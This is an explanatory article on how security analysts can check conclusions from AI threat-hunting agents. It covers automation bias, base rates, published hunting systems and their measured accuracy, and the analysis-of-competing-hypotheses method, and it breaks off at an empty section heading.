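# How security analysts can check the conclusions of automated threat hunting

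## What threat hunting is and what checking an AI's conclusion involves

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and investigates what it finds. The team works from telemetry, the records that computers, networks and accounts produce as they run, such as logins, processes started and connections made. Detection software scans this telemetry and raises an alert when an event matches a rule or departs from the usual pattern. Threat hunting is the practice of searching the telemetry for intruders who triggered no alert, usually by testing a hypothesis about what an attacker may have done. For most of the practice's history, people did this work themselves. AI agents can now carry out much of a hunt, and a human analyst has to decide whether to believe the result.

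### Triage and hunting

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts hunt for threats and do forensic work. Triage means deciding whether an alert or report is malicious or benign, and whether it needs more work. The analyst's final label is called the verdict.

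Volume makes triage hard. According to practitioner reports cited by Ndichu and colleagues, a large company's central log system takes in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. When most alerts turn out to be nothing, analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, and relying on the severity score that the tool assigns. So SOC analysts already deferred to automated output to some extent before they had AI agents.

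Triage starts with an alert, so software has already singled out a machine and a time. A threat hunter starts with a suspicion and all the telemetry, which makes mistakes harder for a reviewer to find. An alert that an analyst wrongly closes is still on file, and a colleague can reopen it. But if a hunter looks in the wrong place, the record of the hunt contains no trace of the intrusion, so nobody has a reason to look again.

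### The hunt cycle

*The PEAK Threat Hunting Framework* by Splunk, which sells software for storing and searching logs, divides a hunt into three phases: Prepare, Execute and Act. Bianco's *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework* works through an example of the choices that a hunting agent also has to make.

The hunter begins with a topic, in this case data theft. A topic is too broad to test, so the hunter narrows it to the hypothesis that someone may be smuggling financial data out by DNS tunnelling. DNS is the service that translates website names into network addresses, and almost every machine is allowed to use it. In DNS tunnelling, an attacker hides stolen data inside the lookups that a machine sends to a domain the attacker controls.

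Next the hunter specifies the actor, behaviour, location and evidence, which Bianco abbreviates as ABLE. The actor is whoever might be doing the tunnelling, and the hunter may leave this open. The behaviour is the tunnelling itself. The location is the finance department's desktops and servers. The evidence is the DNS query log and a description of what tunnelling would look like in it: unusually large or frequent queries, odd record types, or traces of known tunnelling tools. The hunter also sets the period to search and a limit on the effort.

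In the Execute phase, the hunter collects and cleans the logs, then queries them for patterns that support or refute the hypothesis. A large query to an unfamiliar domain supports it, but if every laptop in the company sends the same query each morning, an attack on the finance department is less likely. The first round is often inconclusive, so the hunter revises the hypothesis and queries again. The hunter reports likely malicious activity to the incident response team immediately. In the Act phase, the hunter records whether the hypothesis held, which data was missing, and how to turn the search into a permanent detection rule.

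At the end of a hunt, the hunter reports a finding, which is a conclusion with the evidence offered for it. "We found no tunnelling" is also a conclusion. Bianco suggests that a hunter might set a limit of three days and, if they have found nothing malicious by then, decide that the activity is probably not happening. Busy teams need a rule like this, but how well the result supports that conclusion depends on how good the search was.

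### From human-driven to agent-driven

Much of the field adopted a 2015 definition of threat hunting, which covers any "manual or machine-assisted" process for finding incidents that automated detection missed. Splunk repeated this definition in the framework and added that hunting is "always human-driven", reasoning that the technology of the time lacked curiosity, imagination and the ability to infer unfamiliar attack patterns. Researchers still often describe hunting as human-driven. *ProHunter* (2026), which presents a system for tracing advanced intruders, describes hunting as something analysts do by generating and validating hypotheses in turn.

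The systems have been moving away from that description. In *APThreatHunter*, Abdelwahed, Shafee and Espasa (2025) automated hypothesis generation, the step that had seemed most human. They used an automated planner, a program that takes a description of a system's current state and works out sequences of actions leading to a goal, in this case an attacker's. They tested it on real Android malware and claim that it eliminates the analyst's bias. That claim is too strong, because a planner can only propose attacks that its description of the system allows for, so it carries the bias of whoever wrote that description. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) automates later steps in the cycle, using agents to pick out network traffic worth investigating and a language model to interpret it and write the log queries. Its design keeps a SOC analyst involved in the final decision.

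The person who wrote the 2015 definition has since changed his mind. Writing for Cisco Talos, a security research group, he now proposes "any reasoning-driven process". He argues that reasoning was always the essential ingredient, and that in 2015 only humans could supply it. Now, he says, people can't keep up with the volume and speed of the data, however many a company hires. He also thinks nobody can fully trust the kind of AI that could help. He would therefore give agents narrow hunts, limited credentials and gradually increasing autonomy. People would choose what is worth hunting, since a model's training data cannot contain attacks that nobody has yet seen.

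Under that arrangement, the analyst loses the first-hand knowledge of the hunt that was implicit in the older definition. Analysts who run a hunt themselves know which queries returned nothing, which logs were missing and which odd results they decided not to pursue. When an agent runs it, they know only what its finding contains, unless they check for themselves.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

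Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and neglect information that contradicts it. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of resulting error in *Automation*, a report for NASA. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. They make a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation from the aid, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it.

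Both errors can occur in the DNS hunt. Suppose an agent searches the finance department's logs for oversized queries and reports none, because the attacker has been sending the data in small pieces over several weeks. An analyst who then reads "no evidence of tunnelling" and closes the hunt makes an omission error. Now suppose the agent reports a finance workstation as compromised because it sends long, strange lookups to a single domain. The domain belongs to the company's antivirus product, which packs its file checks into DNS queries, and the software inventory would show this. An analyst who cuts the workstation off from the network without checking the inventory makes a commission error.

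Skitka measured both errors in a simulated flight task. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. When the aid gave no prompt for six events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

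Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, so an aid can cause automation bias and still be worth having. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so they did not follow it out of blind faith. The error rates do not carry over to security analysts, because the students were undergraduates doing a simplified task that demanded constant steering. Few experiments have measured security analysts directly.

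Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means that the analyst monitors the system too little because it usually works. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) reviewed 48 articles on automation in SOCs and treat the two together as over-reliance, in which analysts stop seeking information that would confirm or contradict the tool. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

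Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people ignore a system that is right. False alarms often cause it, according to the summary of human factors research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

An analyst can have the right overall level of trust in an agent and still misjudge its individual findings. Suppose an agent's findings are right 90% of the time, and an analyst accepts 90% of them at random. The analyst's trust matches the agent's reliability, but the analyst accepts wrong findings in 9% of cases and rejects right ones in another 9%. Accepting everything would have led to mistakes in only 10% of cases. To do better than that, the analyst needs a way to tell whether each finding is right.

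### What a low base rate does to the reviewer

How often the agent is right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are malicious. For example, 1,000 machines over ten days make 10,000 machine-days. If an attacker is active on 10 of those machine-days, the base rate is 0.1%. A hunting agent might flag 90% of the compromised machine-days and 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
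|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

The agent's recall, the share of malicious cases that it flags, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are malicious, is 9 in 109, or about 8%. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-flag rate *f*, precision is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, clean cases far outnumber malicious ones, so precision depends mainly on *f*. Raising the agent's recall to 100% would increase precision only to about 9%, while cutting its false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase precision to about 47%.

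Axelsson worked this out for alarm systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of around one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Ndichu and colleagues cite more recent measurements from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. An agent that triaged those alerts with the 90% and 1% rates above would have a precision below 1%.

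The reviewer in the worked example has to read twelve findings for each real intrusion. If a proper check takes 20 minutes (an assumed figure), checking all the findings takes about 36 hours, 33 of them spent on false findings. A reviewer who rejected every finding unread would be right 92% of the time. Roughly one batch of 20 findings in six would contain no true finding. Axelsson expected such odds to "teach" the security officer to ignore every alarm, even if the officer had time to investigate them all. He argued by analogy with studies of power stations and factories, because nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

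According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The effort of checking also matters. In an experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues describe, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

By contrast, all but one of the 9,891 unflagged machine-days are clean, so a reviewer who assumes that no finding means no intrusion is right 99.99% of the time. That figure is almost worthless as a sign of the agent's quality, because an agent that never flagged anything would still be right about 99.9% of all machine-days. The low base rate of intrusions therefore pushes the reviewer towards under-reliance on what the agent reports and omission errors on what it doesn't flag.

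### Three things to check

A reviewer can check a finding by asking whether the evidence exists, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the search missed something. Each question requires different work, and answering one does little to answer the others.

Whether the evidence exists is usually the easiest question to settle. If the agent reports that a finance workstation sent 4,000 oversized queries to one domain on Tuesday night, the reviewer can rerun the agent's search and count the matching records. If the records don't match the machine, date and count in the report, the agent has misreported them.

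The reviewer needs judgement to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The 4,000 queries may be real but still come from the antivirus product. To find out, the reviewer has to consider what else would produce the same records, then check which program sent the queries, who owns the domain, and whether machines in other departments do the same. Attackers deliberately make this harder. For example, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password creates a genuine login record in an employee's name. The Cisco Talos post warns that accurate telemetry can be "faithfully recording a lie", and that AI systems tend to take such data at face value. This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, and the post offers no measurements for it, but the stolen password example shows that a genuine record can still mislead.

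Whether the search missed something is the hardest question to answer, because the reviewer has no particular record to check. The agent may have queried the wrong machines or too short a period, or the relevant log may never have been collected. The threshold for an "oversized" query may have been too high. The hypothesis may also have been too narrow, for example if the agent examined only DNS but the attacker uploaded the files to a website. Even when the agent correctly reports one compromised workstation, it may overlook a second. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) gives reason to expect such misses. It reports a benchmark in which the leading models of the time failed badly at finding malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints.

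To check fully for missed intrusions, an analyst has to repeat the hunt, preferably in a different way, which takes the labour that the agent was meant to save. Spot checks do not help much when intrusions are rare. In the worked example, a reviewer who doubled the workload by also examining 109 randomly chosen unflagged machine-days would have about a 1% chance of including the compromised one, and would still have to recognise it.

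How much an empty result should reassure an analyst depends on how likely the search was to catch the activity. Suppose that, before the hunt, the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is tunnelling data out. If the search would catch tunnelling 90% of the time, finding nothing in three days lowers that chance to about 1%. If the search would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 7%. The analyst may receive the same report in both cases.

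## What automated hunting systems find and show to analysts

An analyst who wants to know whether a search missed something has to start from what the hunting agent provides. Some published systems give the analyst little more than a written conclusion, while others include the queries behind it. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) has one of the fullest descriptions of an agent in commercial use. That agent, Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent, runs in the background for tens of thousands of organisations.

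### From an incident to a timeline

Microsoft's agent starts from an incident, a group of alerts that other software has already linked, and looks for parts of the attack that those alerts missed. New jobs start every few minutes and pick incidents that rank as high priority, involve a critical machine or point to a known attacker. The work falls somewhere between triage and hunting because the agent searches for activity that no alert covered, but only around accounts and machines that already appear in an alert, so it does not search for intruders with no connection to any alert.

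The agent first builds a timeline of activity around the incident. Microsoft's telemetry sits in many tables, each covering one kind of activity, such as email. A language model uses a description of each table to select which ones to query and how far back to look. The agent fetches rows that mention the users, machines or network addresses in the incident. It condenses repetitive rows into summaries and picks out any new users or machines that seem worth following. Then it repeats the process once, starting from those users and machines.

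If an alert names an administrator's account, the first round might show that account logging in to a database server, and the second would fetch the server's records. Freitas and Gharib settled on two rounds because one often missed what the attacker did next, while more than two could quickly add noise and cost.

In a sample of 10,300 incidents, the agent retrieved a median of 3,456 rows per incident and kept a median of 887. A few incidents were far larger, which pulled the averages up to 68,447 rows before condensing and 8,548 after. When the agent merges rows, it may keep only hourly counts and a few sample values. A model selects the columns to group by, which determines which differences between records are kept. In the DNS tunnelling hunt, for example, a summary could show that a workstation sent 4,000 queries to one domain but omit most of the query text, which is where the stolen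 data would be.

The agent then adds context, such as whether a login is unusual for that user and whether an address has a bad reputation. After that, the timeline is fixed. Building it takes 89% of the running time on average, and doing so in one batch lets several incidents share the same queries. But the agent cannot fetch more telemetry in later steps, so if the model skips a relevant table at the start, that data stays missing from the analysis. Freitas and Gharib suggest that future systems could gather evidence as their hypotheses change.

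### Testing explanations

The investigation is a loop between a planner and an executor. The planner reads a summary of the original alerts and lists possible explanations, such as a compromised account, an attacker moving between machines, or ordinary administrative work. It turns these into tasks, each with a hypothesis, the users or machines it concerns, and the evidence that would strengthen or weaken it. The executor searches the timeline for matching rows. A language model then discards rows that seem irrelevant and notes how each remaining row supports the hypothesis, refutes it or puts it in context.

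The first round covers the users and machines in the original alerts. The second examines these in more detail and adds others that the first round found. If the administrator's account had twenty failed logins followed by a success from an unfamiliar address, the first round might test whether somebody guessed the password. A password reset by the same employee a few minutes earlier would be evidence against guessing. The second round might examine the session's activity on the database server.

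The executor leaves existing alerts out of the evidence. Every incident contains alerts that suggest an attack, so an agent that counted them as evidence could confirm an attack because the alerts had suggested one. Excluding them is sensible, but they still influence what the agent investigates because the planner reads them before it writes any hypotheses.

*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) divides the investigation among four AI agents, called the Analyst, the Investigator, the Leader and the Reporter. It uses records of which programs each program started, which files it opened and which addresses it contacted. A detection module first flags programs that behave differently from others of the same name, such as a web server that starts searching through files.

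The Analyst agent compares each flagged item with normal examples and labels it anomalous or benign. The Investigator reconstructs what the attacker did with each confirmed item and proposes related files, programs and connections, which the Analyst must approve. The Leader tries to arrange the approved items into the stages of an attack. If a stage is missing or an item doesn't fit, the Leader forms a hypothesis about why and has the Analyst and Investigator test it. The Reporter writes up the result for human readers.

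When Yan and colleagues write that the Analyst validated a lead, they mean that a language model accepted another agent's suggestion. They argue that this cross-checking reduces hallucination, in which a model produces claims that have no basis in the data. One of their own tests suggests that its effectiveness depends heavily on what the checker can compare against. When they removed the Analyst's examples of normal behaviour, it kept confirming odd items as attacks, and the investigation grew until it ran out of computing resources, before the Leader could correct the Analyst. A second agent is therefore a weak safeguard unless it has information the first one lacked.

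### What reaches the analyst

If Microsoft's agent concludes that there is malicious activity beyond the original alerts, it raises a new alert. According to Freitas and Gharib, the alert contains a title, a description, a severity, the matching attacker techniques, advice on what to do, the users and machines involved, and supporting evidence. Their sample alert has high severity and describes failed logins followed by a success from an address new to that user. The recommended steps are to isolate the machine and reset the user's credentials.

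The list does not include refuting evidence, although the executor collects it. An analyst may therefore not learn which innocent explanations the agent considered or what evidence it found for them, and would have to work these out again to challenge the conclusion. The list also omits the agent's queries, so an analyst who wants to repeat the search has to write new ones.

Before an alert goes out, automatic checks confirm that it has the right format and rests on evidence from the timeline. The agent suppresses alerts that fail these checks or repeat known activity. At earlier stages, when a model keeps returning invalid output, the agent drops the affected search plan, task or row of evidence. These rules protect customers from invented findings, but dropping a search plan also narrows the search. The effect is probably small, since only 0.46% of model responses break the required format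 and many of those succeed on a retry. The agent raises alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigates. In the rest, the customer gets no new alert, whether the agent searched well or badly.

Some systems give the analyst a place to start a hunt. *Evidence-Grounded Retrieval for Investigation Hunt Lead Generation from CTI Reports* (Prakash, Nour and colleagues, 2026) presents AHLERT, which turns published reports about attackers into hunt leads, specific hypotheses with enough detail to test. AHLERT splits a report into passages and looks for related material in a store of past reports and in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques. If the report mentions a scheduled task, for example, AHLERT can link it to a known group that uses scheduled tasks and then to that group's other tools.

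A language model drafts leads from this material, and a verification step discards any lead that no retrieved passage supports. Each lead is meant to include its supporting evidence, the attacker technique and queries that the hunter can run. However, the example prompt that Prakash and colleagues print has no query field in its output format. The fields cover a summary, ratings of severity, priority and impact, and the hosts, users, events and time window to examine, so a hunter who received only those would still have to write the query.

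"Evidence" also means something different in AHLERT than in Microsoft's agent. AHLERT's evidence comes from reports about other intrusions and from the catalogue. It can show that a group has used scheduled tasks before, but the hunter still has to search the telemetry to find out whether anyone has done so on their own network.

Google's agent runs the whole hunt and, of these systems, gives the analyst the most detailed record of it. According to Google's *Threat Hunt agent overview*, the analyst chooses an attacker, campaign, type of malware, tool or technique, and a period of up to 30 days. The agent then works alone, usually for 60 to 90 minutes. It returns a verdict of "Substantial Evidence", "Evidence Found" or "Threat Not Found", with a written summary and a timeline of the hunt's steps. For each step, the timeline shows the question the agent asked, the exact query it ran, the number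 of relevant events and what the agent concluded from them.

An analyst with that record can rerun a query to see whether the evidence exists, or widen a threshold to see whether the search was too narrow. The verdict alone is much less informative. Google defines "Threat Not Found" as meaning that the agent detected no evidence of the behaviour, which is a weaker claim than the label suggests. None of the three verdicts covers missing logs, and a count of zero events could mean that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it. The 30-day limit also matters because *ProHunter* cites intrusion campaigns that last up to 90 days.

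Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has described hunting agents in two settings. Thinkst's *Exploring the AI Automation Boundary for Threat Hunting at Datadog* (2026) is the abstract of a conference talk about Datadog's experience with its own hunts. The team automated three tasks: writing queries to test a hypothesis, refining them, and narrowing the results to the most important evidence. It began with one agent and moved to a coordinating agent that hands work to others. The talk mainly covers trust, hallucinations, evaluation, and where AI speeds up the work or creates new risks. Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026* lists the speaker, Arthi Nagarajan, as an engineer for internal threat detection, so the team faced these problems while building an agent for its own colleagues.

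Datadog also offers customers a preview of a hunting product. In *Automate threat hunting with Datadog Cloud SIEM*, Chan and Storer show its output as a graph of the investigation, with branches for different hypotheses and the findings attached to them. This layout could help an analyst notice that the agent dropped an explanation early. Chan and Storer expect analysts to spend their time validating critical findings. On the sign-up page, *Bits Threat Hunting*, Datadog promises "validated findings", which could lead a customer to think this validation has already been done. Neither page includes an accuracy test.

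Orbie, a smaller system that two practitioners built for their own hunting, connects a language model to 16 data sources and guides it with written instructions. In rud.is' *Unprompted Spring 2026 Threat Hunting in the Matrix* (2026), one of them gives its central rule as "never assume, always query, show your work". If the rule is only one of those instructions, the model may not always follow it, but a program that logs every query would keep a record regardless.

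### What the analyst never sees

Every hunt discards almost all the telemetry it touches, some of it before the agent begins. Databricks' *Mo Agents Mo Problems* describes a hunting platform whose agents can query only precomputed summaries of the telemetry. If the summaries leave out a detail, neither the agents nor anyone who checks their work against the same summaries can find it.

*ProHunter*, which hunts by matching patterns of activity, makes a similar trade-off to save memory. Its compact record replaces the names of programs, files and connections with 14 general types, such as "utility program" or "temporary file". This lets it match a vague description of an attack to the precise events in a log, but a reviewer needs the original logs to find out which program was involved. Software extracts the attack pattern from a threat report, and a person corrects it before the search starts.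 This is a good place for human effort because a mistake in the pattern would affect everything the search found.

ProvAgent discards many items after the search has begun. On one test dataset, the detection module flagged 1,960 items, of which 19 belonged to an attack. The AI agents are therefore right to reject most of what it flags, but the human reader gets a report on the items they didn't reject. The Reporter has instructions to give the reasons behind each malicious verdict but has no instructions about the benign ones.

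The Leader can also dismiss confirmed items as false positives if the agents run out of leads and the remaining items still don't form a coherent attack. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this could go wrong when an attack doesn't follow the usual stages. They also note that ProvAgent investigates each day separately, which can break a long campaign into fragments. If an intruder left one odd trace a day, no single day might contain enough evidence to show a coherent attack, and the Leader could dismiss every trace.

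AHLERT removes leads that don't match the organisation's list of machines and services. This spares hunters from searching for attacks on equipment the organisation doesn't own. But organisations often have unlisted machines, and the filter could remove leads about them. As a partial safeguard, AHLERT keeps all the leads if the filter would remove every one.

| System | What the analyst sees | What the analyst can re-run | What the analyst can redirect | What the system discards first |
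|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agent | An alert with a description, advice and supporting evidence | No queries among the listed contents | Nothing during the hunt; customers can grade alerts afterwards | Unselected tables, detail lost in summaries, rows judged irrelevant, alerts that fail the checks |
| AHLERT | Ranked leads, each with a hypothesis, a technique and its source | Queries, although the printed output format has no field for them | The report, the task instructions, the list of assets, and the hunt itself | Weakly related passages, unsupported leads, leads that match no listed asset |
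| ProvAgent | A written report and a graph of the attack | No queries described in the report | Nothing described | Items the AI Analyst labels benign, unsupported hypotheses, items that fit no attack story |
| Google's agent | A verdict, a summary and the steps of the hunt | The exact queries | The threat, period and environment, at the start only | Events judged irrelevant, which the analyst can recover by running the query again |
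| Datadog's product | A graph of hypotheses and findings | Not described | Threat intelligence that the customer supplies | Not described |

In most of these systems, analysts can't correct the agent partway through a hunt. Google's agent lets them start another hunt, but the preview allows only five a day. Microsoft's customers don't instruct its agent at all. AHLERT leaves the most control with the analyst, mainly because it stops before the search, which also means it saves the least labour.

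### How often the findings are right

Microsoft's agent is the only one of these systems with published results from customers. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and marked 871 as correct, which gives a precision of 80.1%. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for alerts about how an attacker first got in. Freitas and Gharib explain that early signs of an attack come with little context and can look like a harmless but unusual login.

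A review of the false alerts showed that most came from real but ambiguous records, administrative work that resembled an attack, or unclear feedback. The agent's checks had generally worked, in that the evidence existed, but the evidence didn't support the conclusion. An automatic check for grounding can't determine whether it does.

Customers chose which alerts to grade, so the 80.1% may not hold for all alerts. For example, if the agent raised 10,000 alerts and half were correct, customers might grade 16% of the correct ones, because those lead to an investigation, and 4% of the wrong ones. They would then grade 800 correct alerts and 200 wrong ones, and the measured precision would be 80% when the true figure was 50%. The measured precision could also be too low, if customers mostly gave feedback to complain. The ten organisations that graded the most alerts supplied only 23% of the grades,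 so a few customers did not determine the result, but that figure doesn't show how customers chose which alerts to grade.

The graders had also seen the agent's explanation before they judged its alerts. A grader who accepted a wrong alert without checking would have marked it as correct, so automation bias would have raised the measured precision. The study had no second group who judged the same cases without the explanation.

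The study also did not measure recall in live use. The agent raised alerts in about 15 of every 100 incidents, and if 80% of those were right, it correctly found hidden activity in 12. Its recall would then be 60% if 20 of the 100 incidents contained hidden activity, but only 20% if 60 did. The published figures would be the same in both cases.

Precision also depends on how common malicious activity is in the data the agent starts from. In the first of those two cases, the agent would have wrongly flagged 3 of the 80 clean incidents. If an agent with the same detection and false-positive rates searched ordinary machine-days, of which one in 1,000 was malicious, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. Microsoft's agent avoids this problem by working on incidents that are already suspicious, so its precision is a poor guide to how well an agent would do on an open-ended hunt.

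To estimate recall, Freitas and Gharib ran a separate test on 10 complex incidents. They removed all the alerts for one phase of each attack and had experts judge whether the agent could rediscover that phase from the raw telemetry. With GPT-5.4, the agent's precision was 0.97 and its recall 0.66, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.78. A simpler version, in which the model judged each row of the timeline separately, had an F1 score of 0.52, so the planner and executor improved performance substantially.

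With a recall of 0.66, the agent missed about a third of the hidden activity, even though the test conditions were fairly easy. Every incident was complex, with an average of 10 alerts left visible and 3.4 hidden. The hidden activity had also triggered alerts originally, so existing detection software could catch it. Attackers who have avoided every alert are likely to be harder to find. The live results came from a different version of the agent, which used an older model, GPT-4.1, and scored 0.65 in this test.

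Microsoft's experts separately reviewed 1,764 alerts from the agent to see whether they added anything new. They found that 88.8% identified a user, machine or other item that the original alerts had not, and only 1.5% were redundant or of little value. The reviewers judged novelty by comparing these alerts with the original ones, so a false alert about a new machine would also count as new.

The evidence for AHLERT is weaker. Across three language models, its leads had an average F1 of 0.85 against a set of reference leads, compared with 0.36 for the same models on their own. But an expert prepared the reference leads by starting from AHLERT's output with one of those models, and AHLERT scored 1.00 with that model. Prakash and colleagues say this score should not count as an independent comparison, and without it the average is 0.77.

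Even that figure probably overstates how well AHLERT works, because the reference leads follow its format and leads worded like them score higher. When an expert rated the leads directly, AHLERT raised the two remaining models' scores by only about 3 points out of 100, from 65.0 to 68.0 and from 68.6 to 71.5. All the tests used four reports about a single group of attackers, and no working SOC has tried the system.

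Yan and colleagues tested ProvAgent on recordings of staged attacks, for which they had a full list of the malicious files, programs and addresses. In one attack on a web browser, the detection module found 4 of the 17 malicious items. After the investigation, ProvAgent had found 16 with GPT-5.2 but only 9 with DeepSeek-V3.2. An analyst dealing with a real intruder would have no such list to check the report against, and a report that covered only 9 of the 17 items could still seem coherent.

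## What makes a finding possible to check

A well-written report can still miss half of an attack, so an analyst needs more from a finding than a convincing explanation. Researchers who study intelligence analysis and decision support have proposed several other things a finding should contain. An invented case makes their proposals easier to compare.

At 02:10, a service account logs in to a company's file server from a machine it has never used before. A service account is used by software instead of a person, and this one belongs to the backup system. Fifteen minutes later, it creates a large archive file. A hunting agent reports that somebody has stolen the account's password and is collecting files to take out of the network. Alternatively, the backup team may have moved its nightly job to a new machine.

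### Comparing rival explanations

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. One chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out a method for choosing between explanations. Heuer argues that analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely, look for evidence that fits it, and stop once they have some, even though most of that evidence usually fits other explanations too.

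Heuer's method starts with a list of all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably from a group of people with different backgrounds. The analyst then lists the evidence for and against each one, including any expected evidence that is missing, and makes a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. For each row, the analyst judges how well the evidence fits each hypothesis and deletes items that fit them all equally well, which he calls non-diagnostic. Next, the analyst works down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely. Finally, the analyst tests how far the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence, reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, and says which future events would change the assessment.

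The agent's two main facts in the backup case are almost useless by this standard, because a thief and a relocated backup job would both log in from a new machine and pack files into an archive. The analyst needs facts that one explanation predicts better than the other. Suppose the analyst has three such facts: the machine isn't on the company's list of backup servers, no change ticket (the record of a planned change) covers moving the job, and the archive is in a temporary folder instead of the backup store. The percentages below are invented.

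| Evidence | How often a theft would produce it | How often a migration would produce it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machine, then an archive | Nearly always | Nearly always | About 1 |
| Machine not on the server list | 80% | 8% | 10 |
| No change ticket | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| Archive in a temporary folder | 60% | 20% | 3 |

Heuer also suggests recording how easily an adversary could fake each item. He warns against rejecting deception just because there is no sign of it, since a competent deceiver would leave few signs. For example, an intruder might well choose 02:10 because the backups run then.

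### Adding up the evidence

Counting the evidence against each explanation favors theft, because three items count against migration and none against theft. But the count doesn't reflect how common thefts and migrations are. Heuer says that counting gives only a rough ranking, and that analysts can put probabilities in the matrix for more precision.

The likelihood ratio in the last column is the number of times more often a theft would produce the evidence than a migration would. Suppose that 99 out of 100 past cases like this one were migrations, which makes the prior odds of theft 1:99. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by each likelihood ratio:

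(1/99) × 10 × 2 × 3 = 60/99

Odds of 60 to 99 correspond to a probability of 60/159, or about 38%. Theft is still the less likely explanation, although every diagnostic item is evidence for it.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each item adds new information. Suppose the backup team updates the server list and files the ticket at the same time, so that whenever a new machine is missing from the list, its ticket is missing too. Then the missing ticket adds no information once the analyst knows the machine is unlisted. The two facts occur together in 80% of thefts and 8% of migrations, so their combined ratio is 10 instead of 20. The odds of theft fall to 30 to 99, and the probability to about 23%. This double counting is easy to miss in a matrix with a row for each fact. Hunting agents create the same problem when they list several alerts caused by one login.

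Both figures are based on theft and migration being the only possible explanations. If an administrator might also have been testing a restore, the chance of theft would be lower still.

### Tests of Heuer's method

Heuer describes his method as "surprisingly effective" and "proven". Controlled tests give little support to that claim.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation into two groups. One group had half a day's training in the method and used it in the test. The other had no training and used whatever approach they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was within it. The correct answer was a tribe with 30% of the population, to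 which he had a 46% chance of belonging. He had a 31% chance of belonging to the largest tribe, which had 45% of the population.

Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the right tribe (36%), as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 24 percentage points worse with training to 29 points better, so the result doesn't rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm.

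The analysts' written work shows more clearly what the training changed. Of the trained analysts, 80% considered how diagnostic the evidence was, compared with 32% of the untrained analysts, and 60% tested how sensitive their conclusion was, compared with 4%. But only 12% of the trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 52% of the untrained. In the backup case, an analyst who made a similar omission and started from even odds instead of 1:99 would multiply the same ratios and put the chance of theft at 98%.

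Heuer recommends the method partly because the matrix leaves an audit trail. Yet nine of the 25 trained analysts reached conclusions that didn't match their final matrix. A reviewer reading those matrices would have misunderstood how the analysts decided. Dhami and colleagues could compare reasoning with conclusion for 16 of the untrained analysts, and all 16 were consistent.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that the trained analysts in the same experiment gave probabilities that were marginally less accurate and followed the rules of probability less closely. A separate experiment tested the version of the method that the UK's Cabinet Office taught, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. It found no statistically significant effect on the proportion of participants who showed confirmation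 bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it too does not rule out a modest benefit.

The tribe task supplied all four hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether the method helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which would be the method's most valuable contribution to a hunt. Dhami and colleagues see no reason to expect better results on messier real problems, but they didn't test any. For hunting agents, the sensible parts to keep are the rival explanations and the search for diagnostic evidence. Software can handle the arithmetic, including the prior odds, as long as the analyst can see and change its inputs.

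### Evidence without a recommendation

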